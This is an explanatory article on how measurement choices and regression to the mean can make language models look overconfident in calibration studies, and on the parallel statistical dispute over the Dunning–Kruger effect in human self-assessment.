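# Statistical artifacts that can fake overconfidence findings in AI evaluations

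## What a claim of overconfidence measures

An AI model is overconfident when its confidence in its answers is higher than its rate of correct answers. Researchers look for overconfidence mostly in large language models. They ask a model questions, have it estimate the probability that each answer is correct, and compare those estimates with its accuracy. They usually find overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

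Findings of overconfidence matter because people and programs use a model's confidence to decide which of its outputs to check. But the measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how the researchers chose the questions, collected the confidences, graded the answers and summarised the results, and any of these steps can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Psychologists have long argued over the same problem in studies of people, especially studies of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the reported tendency of poor performers to overrate themselves most.

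### A test of ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions and attaches a percentage to each answer. That percentage is its stated confidence, which is the probability the model gives, in words or numbers, that the answer is correct. The model gives 90% five times, 70% three times and 40% twice, and six of its ten answers are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
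|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +10 points |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 33% | +37 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |
| Mean: 74% | 10 | 6 | 60% | +14 points |

The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. It is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. For example, if a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, three at 70% and two at 40%, its mean confidence is (5 × 90 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 74%. If six of the ten answers are correct, accuracy is 60% and the gap is +14 points.

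A model can have a gap of zero and still be miscalibrated. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A reliability diagram shows how far a model is from this by plotting accuracy on the vertical axis against stated confidence on the horizontal axis. The first three rows of the table give the points (90, 80), (70, 33) and (40, 50). A calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. The points at 90% and 70% lie below it, which is the overconfident side, and the point at 40% lies above it.

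In the overconfidence gap, overconfidence on some answers partly cancels underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel between groups. For these ten answers, ECE is 18 points.

Neither figure measures discrimination, the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs, equal confidence in 7 and lower confidence in 4, so AUROC is (13 + 3.5) / 24, or 0.69.

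A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Subtracting 14 points from every confidence in the table removes the overconfidence gap but leaves AUROC at 0.69, because AUROC depends only on the ranking, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the opposite case, in which a model sees ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three mistakes.

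### Where the confidence and the grades come from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain in the prompt that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. They count a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which makes refusals calibrated by construction.

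Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead read its token probabilities. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of an answer's tokens can serve as a measure of confidence. But that probability can depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five models on four sets of questions, kept the answers and their grades fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its probability. Mean token confidence was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. Confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original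 prompt, so the same answers could support a claim of underconfidence or of overconfidence. Michael and colleagues encountered a further problem with written reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer is C, the token C becomes nearly certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

A third approach asks the model the same question many times and uses the share of answers that agree as its confidence. Of the 27 confidence methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 13 rely on consistency across samples, ten on token probabilities and four on what the model reports about itself. A fourth approach uses verbal hedges, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) converts into numbers to compare with the other three.

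A model's measured confidence can depend on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing. The three sets of replies barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. The number was 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the option. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model that was 90% sure should therefore never have passed. For these models, a claim of overconfidence based only on the number applies only to that format.

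Grading needs as much care because it also affects measured overconfidence. For most tests, a program compares the answer with an answer key. Software tests can check code, and a second language model often grades free text. Kim and Kang first accepted any answer that contained the key's answer or was contained in it, then required an exact match, and accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average. Because the models' stated confidences were the same under both rules, the stricter rule added 10.6 points to the overconfidence gap.

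### Level, slope and calibration error

Papers on overconfidence make three different claims, often under the one word, and different measurement problems threaten each.

A level claim is a claim that mean confidence exceeds accuracy. Michael and colleagues, for example, found mean confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a similar result for more recent models, which had to find facts in folders of financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% confidence but got 82.9% right, a gap of 15.6 points. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence and got 89% right. Unusually hard questions, faulty grading, or anything else that lowers accuracy without changing confidence can undermine a level claim. Sánchez's audit found that the grading program had marked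 correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", so grading errors may account for some of the 15.6 points. The result also depends on the mix of questions. Most of the models that were overconfident on average in the study by Michael and colleagues were underconfident on its science trivia and reading comprehension questions.

A slope claim holds that the gap is larger where performance is worse. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) defines the gap as perceived performance minus actual performance and compares it between six models and, within a model, between 37 programming languages. It reports more overconfidence in weaker models and in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. A slope claim can be true even if every model is underconfident, as long as the weakest are the least underconfident. Its particular weakness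 is that it uses accuracy twice, once to sort the models or languages and once to calculate the gap, so bad luck that lowers a language's score also raises its gap.

A calibration-error claim is that an unsigned error such as ECE is large. This does not by itself show overconfidence, because underconfidence also raises the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic questions, but that a model which was always right and always gave 0% confidence would have an error of 100%. In a milder, real case, from the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and had an ECE of 0.069, or 6.9 points. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report the same ECE, 0.10, for two models on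 HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident by 9.0 points (98.4% confidence, 89.4% accuracy), while Claude Haiku 4.5 was underconfident by 8.9 points (74.0% confidence, 82.9% accuracy).

A low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers are right, either. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the models' stated confidences had an ECE of 0.033 once recalibrated, compared with 0.068 for agreement among repeated samples. The stated confidences had a low ECE because they clustered near the models' overall accuracy, but sample agreement was about twice as good at separating the questions the models got right from those they got wrong.

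### Artifacts, and real gaps with the wrong explanation

An artifact is a result that the measurement procedure would produce even if the model lacked the fault the result seems to show. Researchers can check for one by running the same procedure on a perfectly calibrated model, or on a model with perfect self-knowledge, which states its true chance of success on every question. If the result is the same, it is not evidence of the fault.

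The ten answers above do badly on this test. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same ten confidences would get 7.4 answers right on average, but about 23% of the time it would get six or fewer right by chance, and so show a gap of at least 14 points. Its expected ECE is 17.8 points, almost the same as the 18 points measured in the example.

Chance can also make overconfidence appear to grow as competence falls. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the subject, and always states 70% confidence. If it happens to get five of ten questions right in one subject and nine of ten in another, its confidence minus its score is +20 points in the first and −20 in the second. Across many subjects, lower scores will therefore come with greater apparent overconfidence, even though the model's stated confidence always equals its true chance of success.

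Grading errors can also make a model look overconfident. Ghosh and Panday report that Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag with an average confidence of 91.6%. HellaSwag offers four endings per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A score so far below that suggests that something went wrong in reading or grading the answers. If so, a model with perfect self-knowledge would have received much the same grades and also shown a very large gap between confidence and accuracy.

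Some designs leave artifacts little room. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's, and finds the first higher. Hard questions and wrong keys affect both conditions alike, so they cannot produce the difference. (The difference alone does not settle which of the two confidences is closer to the truth.)

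A result can also survive the test and still mislead, because the gap is real but the explanation for it is wrong. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q* and has a lower accuracy *a*. Its overconfidence gap and its ECE are then both *q* − *a*. If two models always state 100% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their gaps are 10 and 40 points. These gaps are real, since a calibrated model would not have them, and anyone who trusts the weaker model is worse off. But both models always state the same confidence, so the slope comes from the difference in accuracy. It would be a mistake to infer that low ability had made the weaker model worse at judging its own answers.

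That inference is close to the one Ghosh and Panday draw. Across their four tests, Kimi K2 scored 23.3% with a mean confidence of 95.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.9% with a mean confidence of 99.5%. Kimi K2 was therefore nearly 58 points less accurate but fewer than 4 points less confident. If incompetence impaired self-assessment, one would expect Kimi K2's confidence to track its correctness less well than Gemini's does, but the correlation is higher for Kimi K2 (0.10) than for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.01). Both correlations are weak, and they fit a simpler explanation in which both models report near-certainty whatever the question and Kimi K2 is wrong far more often.

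## The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect in people

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning concluded from tests of Cornell undergraduates that people who lack a skill also lack the means of noticing it. They had asked the students how well they had done, and the weakest overrated themselves most. Critics soon replied that random numbers produce nearly the same pattern. The two sides still disagree, mainly about what such data can show.

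### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. In the others, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, 84 answered 20 grammar questions, and 140 tried ten Wason selection puzzles, which involve choosing which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. The students then guessed their percentile, which is roughly the share of the other students they had beaten, with 50 as average. Except in the joke study, they also guessed how many questions they had got right.

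Kruger and Dunning then ranked the students by score, cut the ranking into quarters, and compared each quarter's average percentile with its average guess.

| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own guess | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Wason puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

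In the joke study, people in the bottom quarter similarly scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th. On the graph that made the effect famous, the actual percentiles necessarily climb steeply from the bottom quarter to the top, because Kruger and Dunning formed the quarters from those same scores. The line of guesses is much flatter, starting far above the actual line and ending somewhat below it.

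Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people carry a dual burden. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes bad sentences, and for the same reason can't see what is wrong with them. Since people generally pick the answers that look best, those who can't spot errors will assume their answers are good. Kruger and Dunning explained the modesty of the top quarter differently. Good students know roughly how well they did, but they assume everyone else found the test easy too.

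Two follow-up experiments tested this explanation more directly. Some weeks after the grammar test, students from the top and bottom quarters graded five of their classmates' papers. The grades the top students gave correlated 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Seeing the other papers led the top students to raise their estimates of their own percentile, while the bottom students' estimates barely changed.

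The other experiment used the Wason puzzles. After the test, a random half of the students spent ten minutes learning to solve such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then looked at their own answers again. Bottom-quarter students had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten. Those who had the training lowered their estimate from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

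### The same graph from random numbers

Kruger and Dunning considered the objection that their finding reflected regression to the mean. If self-ratings and scores are imperfectly correlated, people with extreme scores will on average have less extreme self-ratings, so the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves and the highest will underestimate themselves. Kruger and Dunning wrote in 1999 that regression "virtually guarantees" overestimation at the bottom, but they thought it could not explain how much larger the error was there than at the top.

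Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, argued that regression to the mean could produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern even if low scorers had as much insight into their performance as high scorers, provided that people in general think they are better than average. (Krueger is not the Kruger the effect is named after.) Regression makes low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves. The general optimism then adds to the error at the bottom and subtracts from the error at the top.

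Random numbers make the argument easy to check. Suppose a large number of imaginary students each have a random test percentile and an unrelated random self-rating, both spread evenly from 0 to 100, and are sorted into quarters by test score. The bottom quarter's scores run from 0 to 25 and average 12.5. Its self-ratings are unrelated to its scores, so they average 50, like everyone else's. The bottom quarter therefore appears to overestimate itself by 37.5 points. The last column of the table repeats the exercise with random self-ratings that average 61, the average percentile that students in the logic study gave their own test performance.

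| Quarter by score | Average percentile | Error when self-ratings average 50 | Error when self-ratings average 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +37.5 | +48.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | +12.5 | +23.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | −12.5 | −1.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | −37.5 | −26.5 |

In the real logic study, the bottom quarter of students overestimated their performance by 50 points, and the top quarter underestimated theirs by 18. Imaginary students who know nothing about their own performance would make errors within 2 points of the real ones in the bottom quarter and within 9 points in the top quarter.

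Ackerman, Beier and Bowen published a similar simulation in 2002, which Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* reproduces. They generated 500 pairs of random numbers, a score and a self-rating for each imaginary person, with a correlation of 0.19 to represent slight self-knowledge. The bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean on scores but only 0.21 below on self-ratings. The top quarter averaged 1.36 above on scores and 0.27 above on self-ratings.

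Kruger and Dunning rejected the regression explanation mainly because their graph is lopsided, whereas random data without a general bias give a symmetrical one. Across their four studies, the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times the top quarter's. Regression alone would make the two about equal.

The asymmetry is a fair objection to regression alone, but a weak one to regression combined with general optimism. In the four studies, students' average self-rating was about 17 percentile points above the true average of 50. Suppose every student shares that optimism, and self-ratings rise by 2 points for every 10-point rise in actual percentile. A student at 12.5, the middle of the bottom quarter, is 37.5 points below average but gives a self-rating only 7.5 points lower than the average student's. Regression therefore contributes an error of +30 points, and optimism raises it to +47.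 In the top quarter, regression contributes −30 and optimism +17, for an error of −13. The error at the bottom is 3.6 times the size of the error at the top, although all the students in this example rate themselves by the same rule.

Krueger and Mueller also ran a replication and found that the errors were no longer lopsided after either regression or the better-than-average belief was statistically removed. They looked for another variable, such as skill at judging one's own answers, that could explain the link between low scores and overestimation, but found none.

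If a shared bias causes the asymmetry, changing the bias should change who appears to misjudge their own performance. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) tested this with tasks that felt either easy or hard. After an easy task, almost everyone claimed to have beaten most others, so the top performers were roughly right and the bottom performers were grossly overconfident. After a hard task, almost everyone claimed to have done badly, so the bottom performers looked accurate and the top performers far too modest. This is hard to reconcile with the view that skill brings insight into one's own performance. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which summarises these experiments and counts Kruger and Dunning among its co-authors, answers that the 1999 tests were not easy, since average scores ran from 49% to 66%, and that poor performers overestimated themselves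 anyway.

Some critics have pushed the statistical argument too far. Economics from the Top Down (2022), a blog, calls the effect "a stunning example of autocorrelation", because the test score appears twice, once on its own and once inside the error (self-rating minus score). Random scores and random self-ratings do produce a strong negative correlation between score and error, about −0.71 if both vary equally. But people with perfect self-knowledge would make no errors, and the graph would show two identical lines. Random self-ratings describe people who have no idea how they did, which is a serious failing, and a real group of such people would include weak performers who overrate themselves. The demonstration shows that the graph can arise when everyone is equally ignorant of their own performance, but it is no evidence that people judge themselves well.

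### Correcting for an unreliable test

Part of the lowest scorers' overestimate comes from bad luck on the test, which lowers a student's score but not their self-rating. Krueger and Mueller made this point in their critique and proposed a correction based on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. When they applied the correction to their own data, much of the misjudgement among both the lowest and highest scorers disappeared.

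In their 2002 reply, Kruger and Dunning accepted that an unreliable test could contribute to the errors but argued that it could not account for all of them. Ehrlinger and her co-authors then tried the correction for unreliability outside the laboratory. They asked 124 psychology students finishing a course exam to estimate their score and percentile, and used a second exam five weeks later to measure reliability. Percentiles on the two exams correlated at 0.52, which they used as the reliability. The standard correction divides the slope of the line relating self-ratings to scores by the reliability, which makes the line steeper. This reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of about 49 percentile points by only about 5. In exam marks, the overestimate fell from 8.4 to 7.2 out of 40.

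They also studied a debating tournament in which nobody learned any results until six rounds were over. Debaters in the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The reliability of judges' scores was higher here, at 0.85, and correcting for it reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of those scores from 2.0 points to 1.9.

Dunning has cited these results ever since as evidence that regression does not explain the effect. They show that luck on the test plays a small part, but the correction was almost bound to show this, because the original slope was so shallow that even a large proportional increase would leave it shallow. In the exam study, the bottom quarter placed itself at the 61st percentile and the top quarter at the 73rd, although their real positions were 72 points apart. The slope of estimated against actual percentile was therefore about 0.17.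 Dividing by 0.52 raises it to about 0.32, still far below the 1 that perfect self-knowledge would give.

The same correction does not change the random-number demonstration. If self-ratings are unrelated to scores, the slope is zero, and dividing zero by 0.52 gives zero, so the bottom quarter still overestimates by 37.5 points. An overestimate that remains after this correction is therefore not evidence against the view that people of all abilities are equally poor judges of themselves.

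Replication Index traces much of the confusion in this debate to the word "regression", which covers two separate problems. The first is luck in the test scores, which a more reliable test would reduce. The second is that self-ratings track actual performance only loosely. This would remain even with a perfect test, because a student who got 60% of the questions right can still misjudge that score. The critics' main argument concerned the second problem, which the reliability correction doesn't address.

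### Looking past the quarters

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared self-assessed with measured intelligence in people from the general community, looking for signs of poor insight that regression to the mean and a shared bias would not produce. If less able people judge themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the trend line. The Glejser test detects this unequal scatter, called heteroskedasticity, by checking whether people's distance from the line, in either direction, changes with ability. If overestimation becomes disproportionately severe at the bottom, the trend line should also bend, so the researchers fitted a curve (a quadratic regression) as well as a straight line. They found little sign of the effect, and the scatter was about the same across the ability range.

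Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected that this equal scatter might come from the way Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted self-ratings into IQ points. They had spaced the answers evenly along the IQ scale, but Hiller thought a conversion based on the normal distribution was more suitable. The same difference in percentile rank covers more IQ points near the extremes. Going from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 4 points, while going from the 85th to the 95th adds about 9. An evenly spaced scale therefore squeezes the extremes together and could hide extra scatter there. However, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reports that the effect still didn't appear when the data were converted as Hiller recommended.

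These tests can miss a deficit in insight that grows steadily as ability falls. Suppose poor insight adds one point of overestimation for every point by which a person falls short of the best score. The trend line gets flatter but stays straight, and the scatter around it stays equal across ability levels, so neither test would detect anything. A result like Gignac and Zajenkowski's therefore counts against a special deficit among the least able, but does not rule out a gradual one.

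Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, built the rival explanations into a mathematical model. They repeated the logic and grammar studies online with about 4,000 people each and, after exclusions, analysed 3,543 people in logic and 3,515 in grammar. Each person answered 20 questions and estimated how many they had got right.

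In their model a person starts with a belief about their own ability, forms an impression of whether each answer was correct, and revises the belief accordingly, using Bayes' rule. The important quantity is ε, the probability that an impression is wrong. At ε = 0 a person always knows whether an answer was right, and at ε = 0.5 they might as well toss a coin. If the chance of answering correctly is *p*, the chance of believing the answer correct is

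(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*).

If people have a 40% chance of misjudging whether each answer is right (ε = 0.4), someone who gets 30% of the questions right will believe they got 46% right, and someone who gets 90% right will believe they got 58% right. A real difference of 60 points shrinks to 12, even though both people are equally good at checking their answers. Prior beliefs also pull estimates together, because a sensible person with only ten or twenty answers to go on gives some weight to what they believed before. As a result, the model's weakest performers overestimate themselves even at ε = 0.

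Jansen and her co-authors compared a version in which everyone has the same ε with one in which ε falls as the score rises, as Kruger and Dunning hypothesised. For grammar, the best shared value was 0.40, and the best varying one fell from 0.45 at a score of zero to 0.35 at a perfect score. For logic, the shared value was 0.45, and the varying one fell from 0.50 to 0.35. The varying version's Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra complexity and is better when lower, was 29 points lower for grammar and 49 lower for logic. Differences of that size are strong evidence that the varying version describes the data better.

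Letting ε, the rate at which people misjudge their own answers, vary reduced the total squared error of the model's predictions by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, which is not evidence of a large effect. In grammar, the typical gap between a person's estimate and the model's prediction fell from 3.76 questions to 3.74. When Jansen and her co-authors plotted the results by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two versions of the model were practically indistinguishable. So even with 3,500 people, that graph cannot settle whether weaker performers are worse at judging their own answers. The deficit may be considerable for the very weakest, since someone with an ε of 0.50 learns nothing from looking at their own answers, but few participants had scores that extreme. According to the fitted values, even the best performers have an ε of 0.35, meaning that they misjudge about a third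 of their answers.

### Designs that avoid the noisy ranking

In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, published in The Psychologist, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala criticized studies of the effect for "double dipping", or using one test score both to rank people and to calculate their overestimates. Dunning (2022) replied in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*.

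Dunning pointed out that some studies avoid this problem. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) had economics students predict their exam mark but ranked them by their grades in earlier courses, so bad luck in the exam could not put a student in the bottom group. The effect was somewhat smaller but still present.

He also cited results from a resuscitation course that did not depend on ranking students by percentile or dividing them into quarters. Of 95 medical students, 36 failed a practical assessment. Only three of those 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of themselves, and 17 did after watching it. Whatever the cause, 33 students wrongly thought they could resuscitate a patient to the required standard, which is good evidence of overconfidence among those who failed.

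The result is weaker evidence that failing students have less insight than others. A student who fails can err only by expecting to pass, so grouping students by outcome fixes the direction of the error in advance. If nearly every student expected to pass, about as few of the 36 who failed would have recognised their failure as in the study, and the 59 who passed would have been right without any special insight. Dunning gives no figure for what the 59 believed. The video result is stronger evidence, because 19 students watched their own failed attempt and still did not recognise that they had failed, as we would expect if they didn't know what correct technique looks like.

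The best evidence for the dual burden is still the 1999 training experiment. Kruger and Dunning assigned the training at random and did not change the original test scores, so regression can't explain why only the trained students lowered their estimates. Ten minutes of instruction let people see mistakes they had missed before. But the experiment used Wason puzzles, which are an unusual task. Every student in the top quarter had a perfect score and the bottom quarter had almost none right, which suggests that students either knew the method or consistently used a wrong one. Learning the right method then shows a student all their errors at once. It is less clear that weak performers misjudge jokes or grammar for this reason.

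Kruger and Dunning also reported that skill at telling right answers from wrong ones accounted statistically for the overestimates, but their measure of that skill nearly duplicated the overestimate itself. They counted how many of the ten answers a student correctly classified as right or wrong. A student with no right answers who believes six are right misclassifies those six and scores four. The untrained bottom-quarter students, who thought they had solved 6.3 puzzles, scored 3.5 on this measure.

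Dunning's later research gives a clearer example of people mistaking an error for knowledge. His team asked people what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but people who think that money grows by the same amount each year confidently say £200. People with no firm theory are more aware that they don't know. Overconfidence was worst among people with a definite wrong rule, which a purely statistical account doesn't predict.

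### The critics' answer

McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, replied that they had never denied the pattern, only that it was evidence for the dual burden. Ranking people by a separate measure removes the double dipping but not regression, which occurs between any two imperfectly correlated measures. Their example is height and weight. Both can be measured almost perfectly, yet the tallest people are on average less extreme in weight than in height, and nobody looks for a psychological cause. They also observed that in Jansen's study the model with unequal insight fitted only slightly better, and that the difference was not visible in the plot by quarters. They are right about the size of the effect, though Dunning is also right that the study favours his hypothesis over the simpler one.

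Later that year, McIntosh and Della Sala, with two other colleagues, published a more direct test in *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022). They registered the design and analysis in advance. The study gave 151 current and former university students visual puzzles, each with one missing piece and two candidate solutions. They used 48 puzzles to measure skill and a separate 90 to measure performance and self-estimation, so luck on one set could not affect the other. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of the 90 puzzles, then estimated their overall score and rank at the end.

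The familiar pattern appeared, with skill on the first set correlating −0.57 with overestimation of rank and −0.43 with overestimation of score. The puzzle-by-puzzle ratings made it possible to investigate the cause, because they showed how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Weaker participants were worse at this, with a correlation of 0.66 between this ability and accuracy on the puzzles, which so far is what Kruger and Dunning would expect.

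Someone who can't make out the pattern in a puzzle, however, has less information to judge their answer by. McIntosh and his co-authors therefore also calculated metacognitive efficiency, or how much of the information behind a person's answers was reflected in their confidence ratings. By this measure, weaker participants did no worse than stronger ones (the correlation with accuracy was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.05). Weaker participants were also less confident in their answers (a correlation of 0.30 between accuracy and average confidence), but not by as much as their performance warranted, so they overestimated themselves more. In an analysis that divided this pattern of overestimation between performance and the measures of insight, performance accounted for nearly all of it.

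McIntosh and his co-authors call this a refutation of the dual-burden account, and for puzzles like these it probably is. People who can't solve a visual puzzle often know that they are guessing, but people who turn over the wrong Wason card or calculate interest by the wrong rule may not notice their mistake. The study doesn't rule out a dual burden in tasks like the last two.

Other statistical explanations include the one in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022), which attributes the pattern to the limits of the marking scale.

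### What each side now accepts

McIntosh and Della Sala accept more of Dunning's case than the word "artifact" suggests. They agree that weak performers overestimate themselves more, and that double dipping can't fully explain this, since the pattern persists without it. They accept that someone who applies a wrong rule, believing it is right, can be genuinely overconfident for a psychological reason. They also expect that the poorest performers will often be the worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they deny that this makes poor performers overconfident, because someone who can't tell which answers are wrong may still have a fair idea of how many are.

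Dunning accepts that the effect shrinks when researchers rank people by a separate measure. He still defends the dual-burden explanation, but he also argues that the effect is real whatever causes it and that "the quarrel is merely over what produces it". This second position is much easier to hold, and it no longer depends on inferring the explanation from the graph. He cites a group of more than 1,100 medical students, in which those who got a D+ or worse in their final exam had expected a B− on average. Replication Index argues that researchers wasted twenty years on a statistical necessity, but agrees that errors like these are real.

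## Regression to the mean when models or subjects are ranked by score

Researchers who look for a Dunning–Kruger effect in AI models usually rank subjects, programming languages or whole models by accuracy, as Kruger and Dunning ranked their students by score. They then check whether overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, shrinks as accuracy rises. It usually does, partly because accuracy is used both to make the ranking and to calculate the gap. Simple algebra gives the pattern to expect when a model's confidence is unrelated to its true ability, and when it matches that ability exactly.

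### The slope built into the gap

Many tests of language models divide their questions into subjects. Let *S* be a model's measured accuracy in a subject and *C* its mean stated confidence there, so that the gap is *C* − *S*. The slope of the gap on the score, meaning the average change in the gap for each extra point of score, is

cov(*C* − *S*, *S*) / var(*S*) = cov(*C*, *S*) / var(*S*) − 1 = *b* − 1.

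Here var is variance, cov is covariance (how much two quantities rise and fall together), and *b* is the slope of confidence on score. If confidence rises by 2 points when score rises by 10, *b* is 0.2 and the gap falls by 8 points.

The gap stays constant only if confidence rises point for point with the score. A model whose confidence is random has a *b* of zero, so the gap has a slope of −1, and each point lost on the test adds a point of apparent overconfidence. The gap also has a slope of −1 for a model that states 90% confidence in every subject.

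Magnus and Peresetsky point out that *b* equals the correlation between the two measures multiplied by the ratio of their spreads:

*b* = *r* × (standard deviation of *C*) / (standard deviation of *S*).

The Dunning–Kruger pattern depends on how much self-assessment and score each vary, as well as on how well they correlate. Critics of the effect often consider only the correlation. Replication Index, for example, calls the pattern a statistical necessity whenever the correlation is imperfect. That is true if the two vary equally. But if they correlate at 0.5 and confidence varies twice as much as the scores, *b* is 1 and the average gap is the same at every score. If they correlate perfectly but confidence varies half as much as the scores, the gap has a slope of −0.5. The second case is closer to what language models do, since many give almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more.

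### Luck in the score

Perfect self-knowledge does not make the slope zero, because a score on a finite test is partly luck. Write the score as *S* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions and *E* is the luck of the particular test. A model that knows its ability in each subject exactly states *C* = *T*. It can't know *E*, so

*b* = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*)).

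This fraction is the reliability of the score. For a model that estimates its abilities perfectly, the slope of the gap is therefore the reliability minus one.

Suppose a model answers 25 questions in each of many subjects. Its accuracy averages 70%, and its true accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance due to luck is roughly 0.7 × 0.3 / 25 = 0.0084, or 84 squared points, and the variance due to real differences is 100 squared points, so the reliability of the scores is 100/184, or about 0.54. In subjects where the model scores 50%, 20 points below its average, its true accuracy is on average only 0.54 × 20 = 11 points below average, or 59%. If its stated confidence matches that true accuracy, it looks 9 points overconfident. In subjects where it scores 90%, its stated confidence is 81% and it looks 9 points underconfident.

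An evaluation can easily end up with samples this small. Ghosh and Panday drew 1,500 questions for each model from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which is about 26 questions per subject. They reported only the overall result, but ranking the subjects in such a sample would produce an artifact like the one in the example. The artifact shrinks quickly as tests get longer, as the next table shows for the same model.

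| Questions per subject | Standard deviation of luck | Reliability | Slope of gap on score | Apparent gap 20 points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 0.54 | −0.46 | +9.1 points |
| 90 | 4.8 points | 0.81 | −0.19 | +3.8 points |
| 250 | 2.9 points | 0.92 | −0.08 | +1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.98 | −0.02 | +0.4 points |

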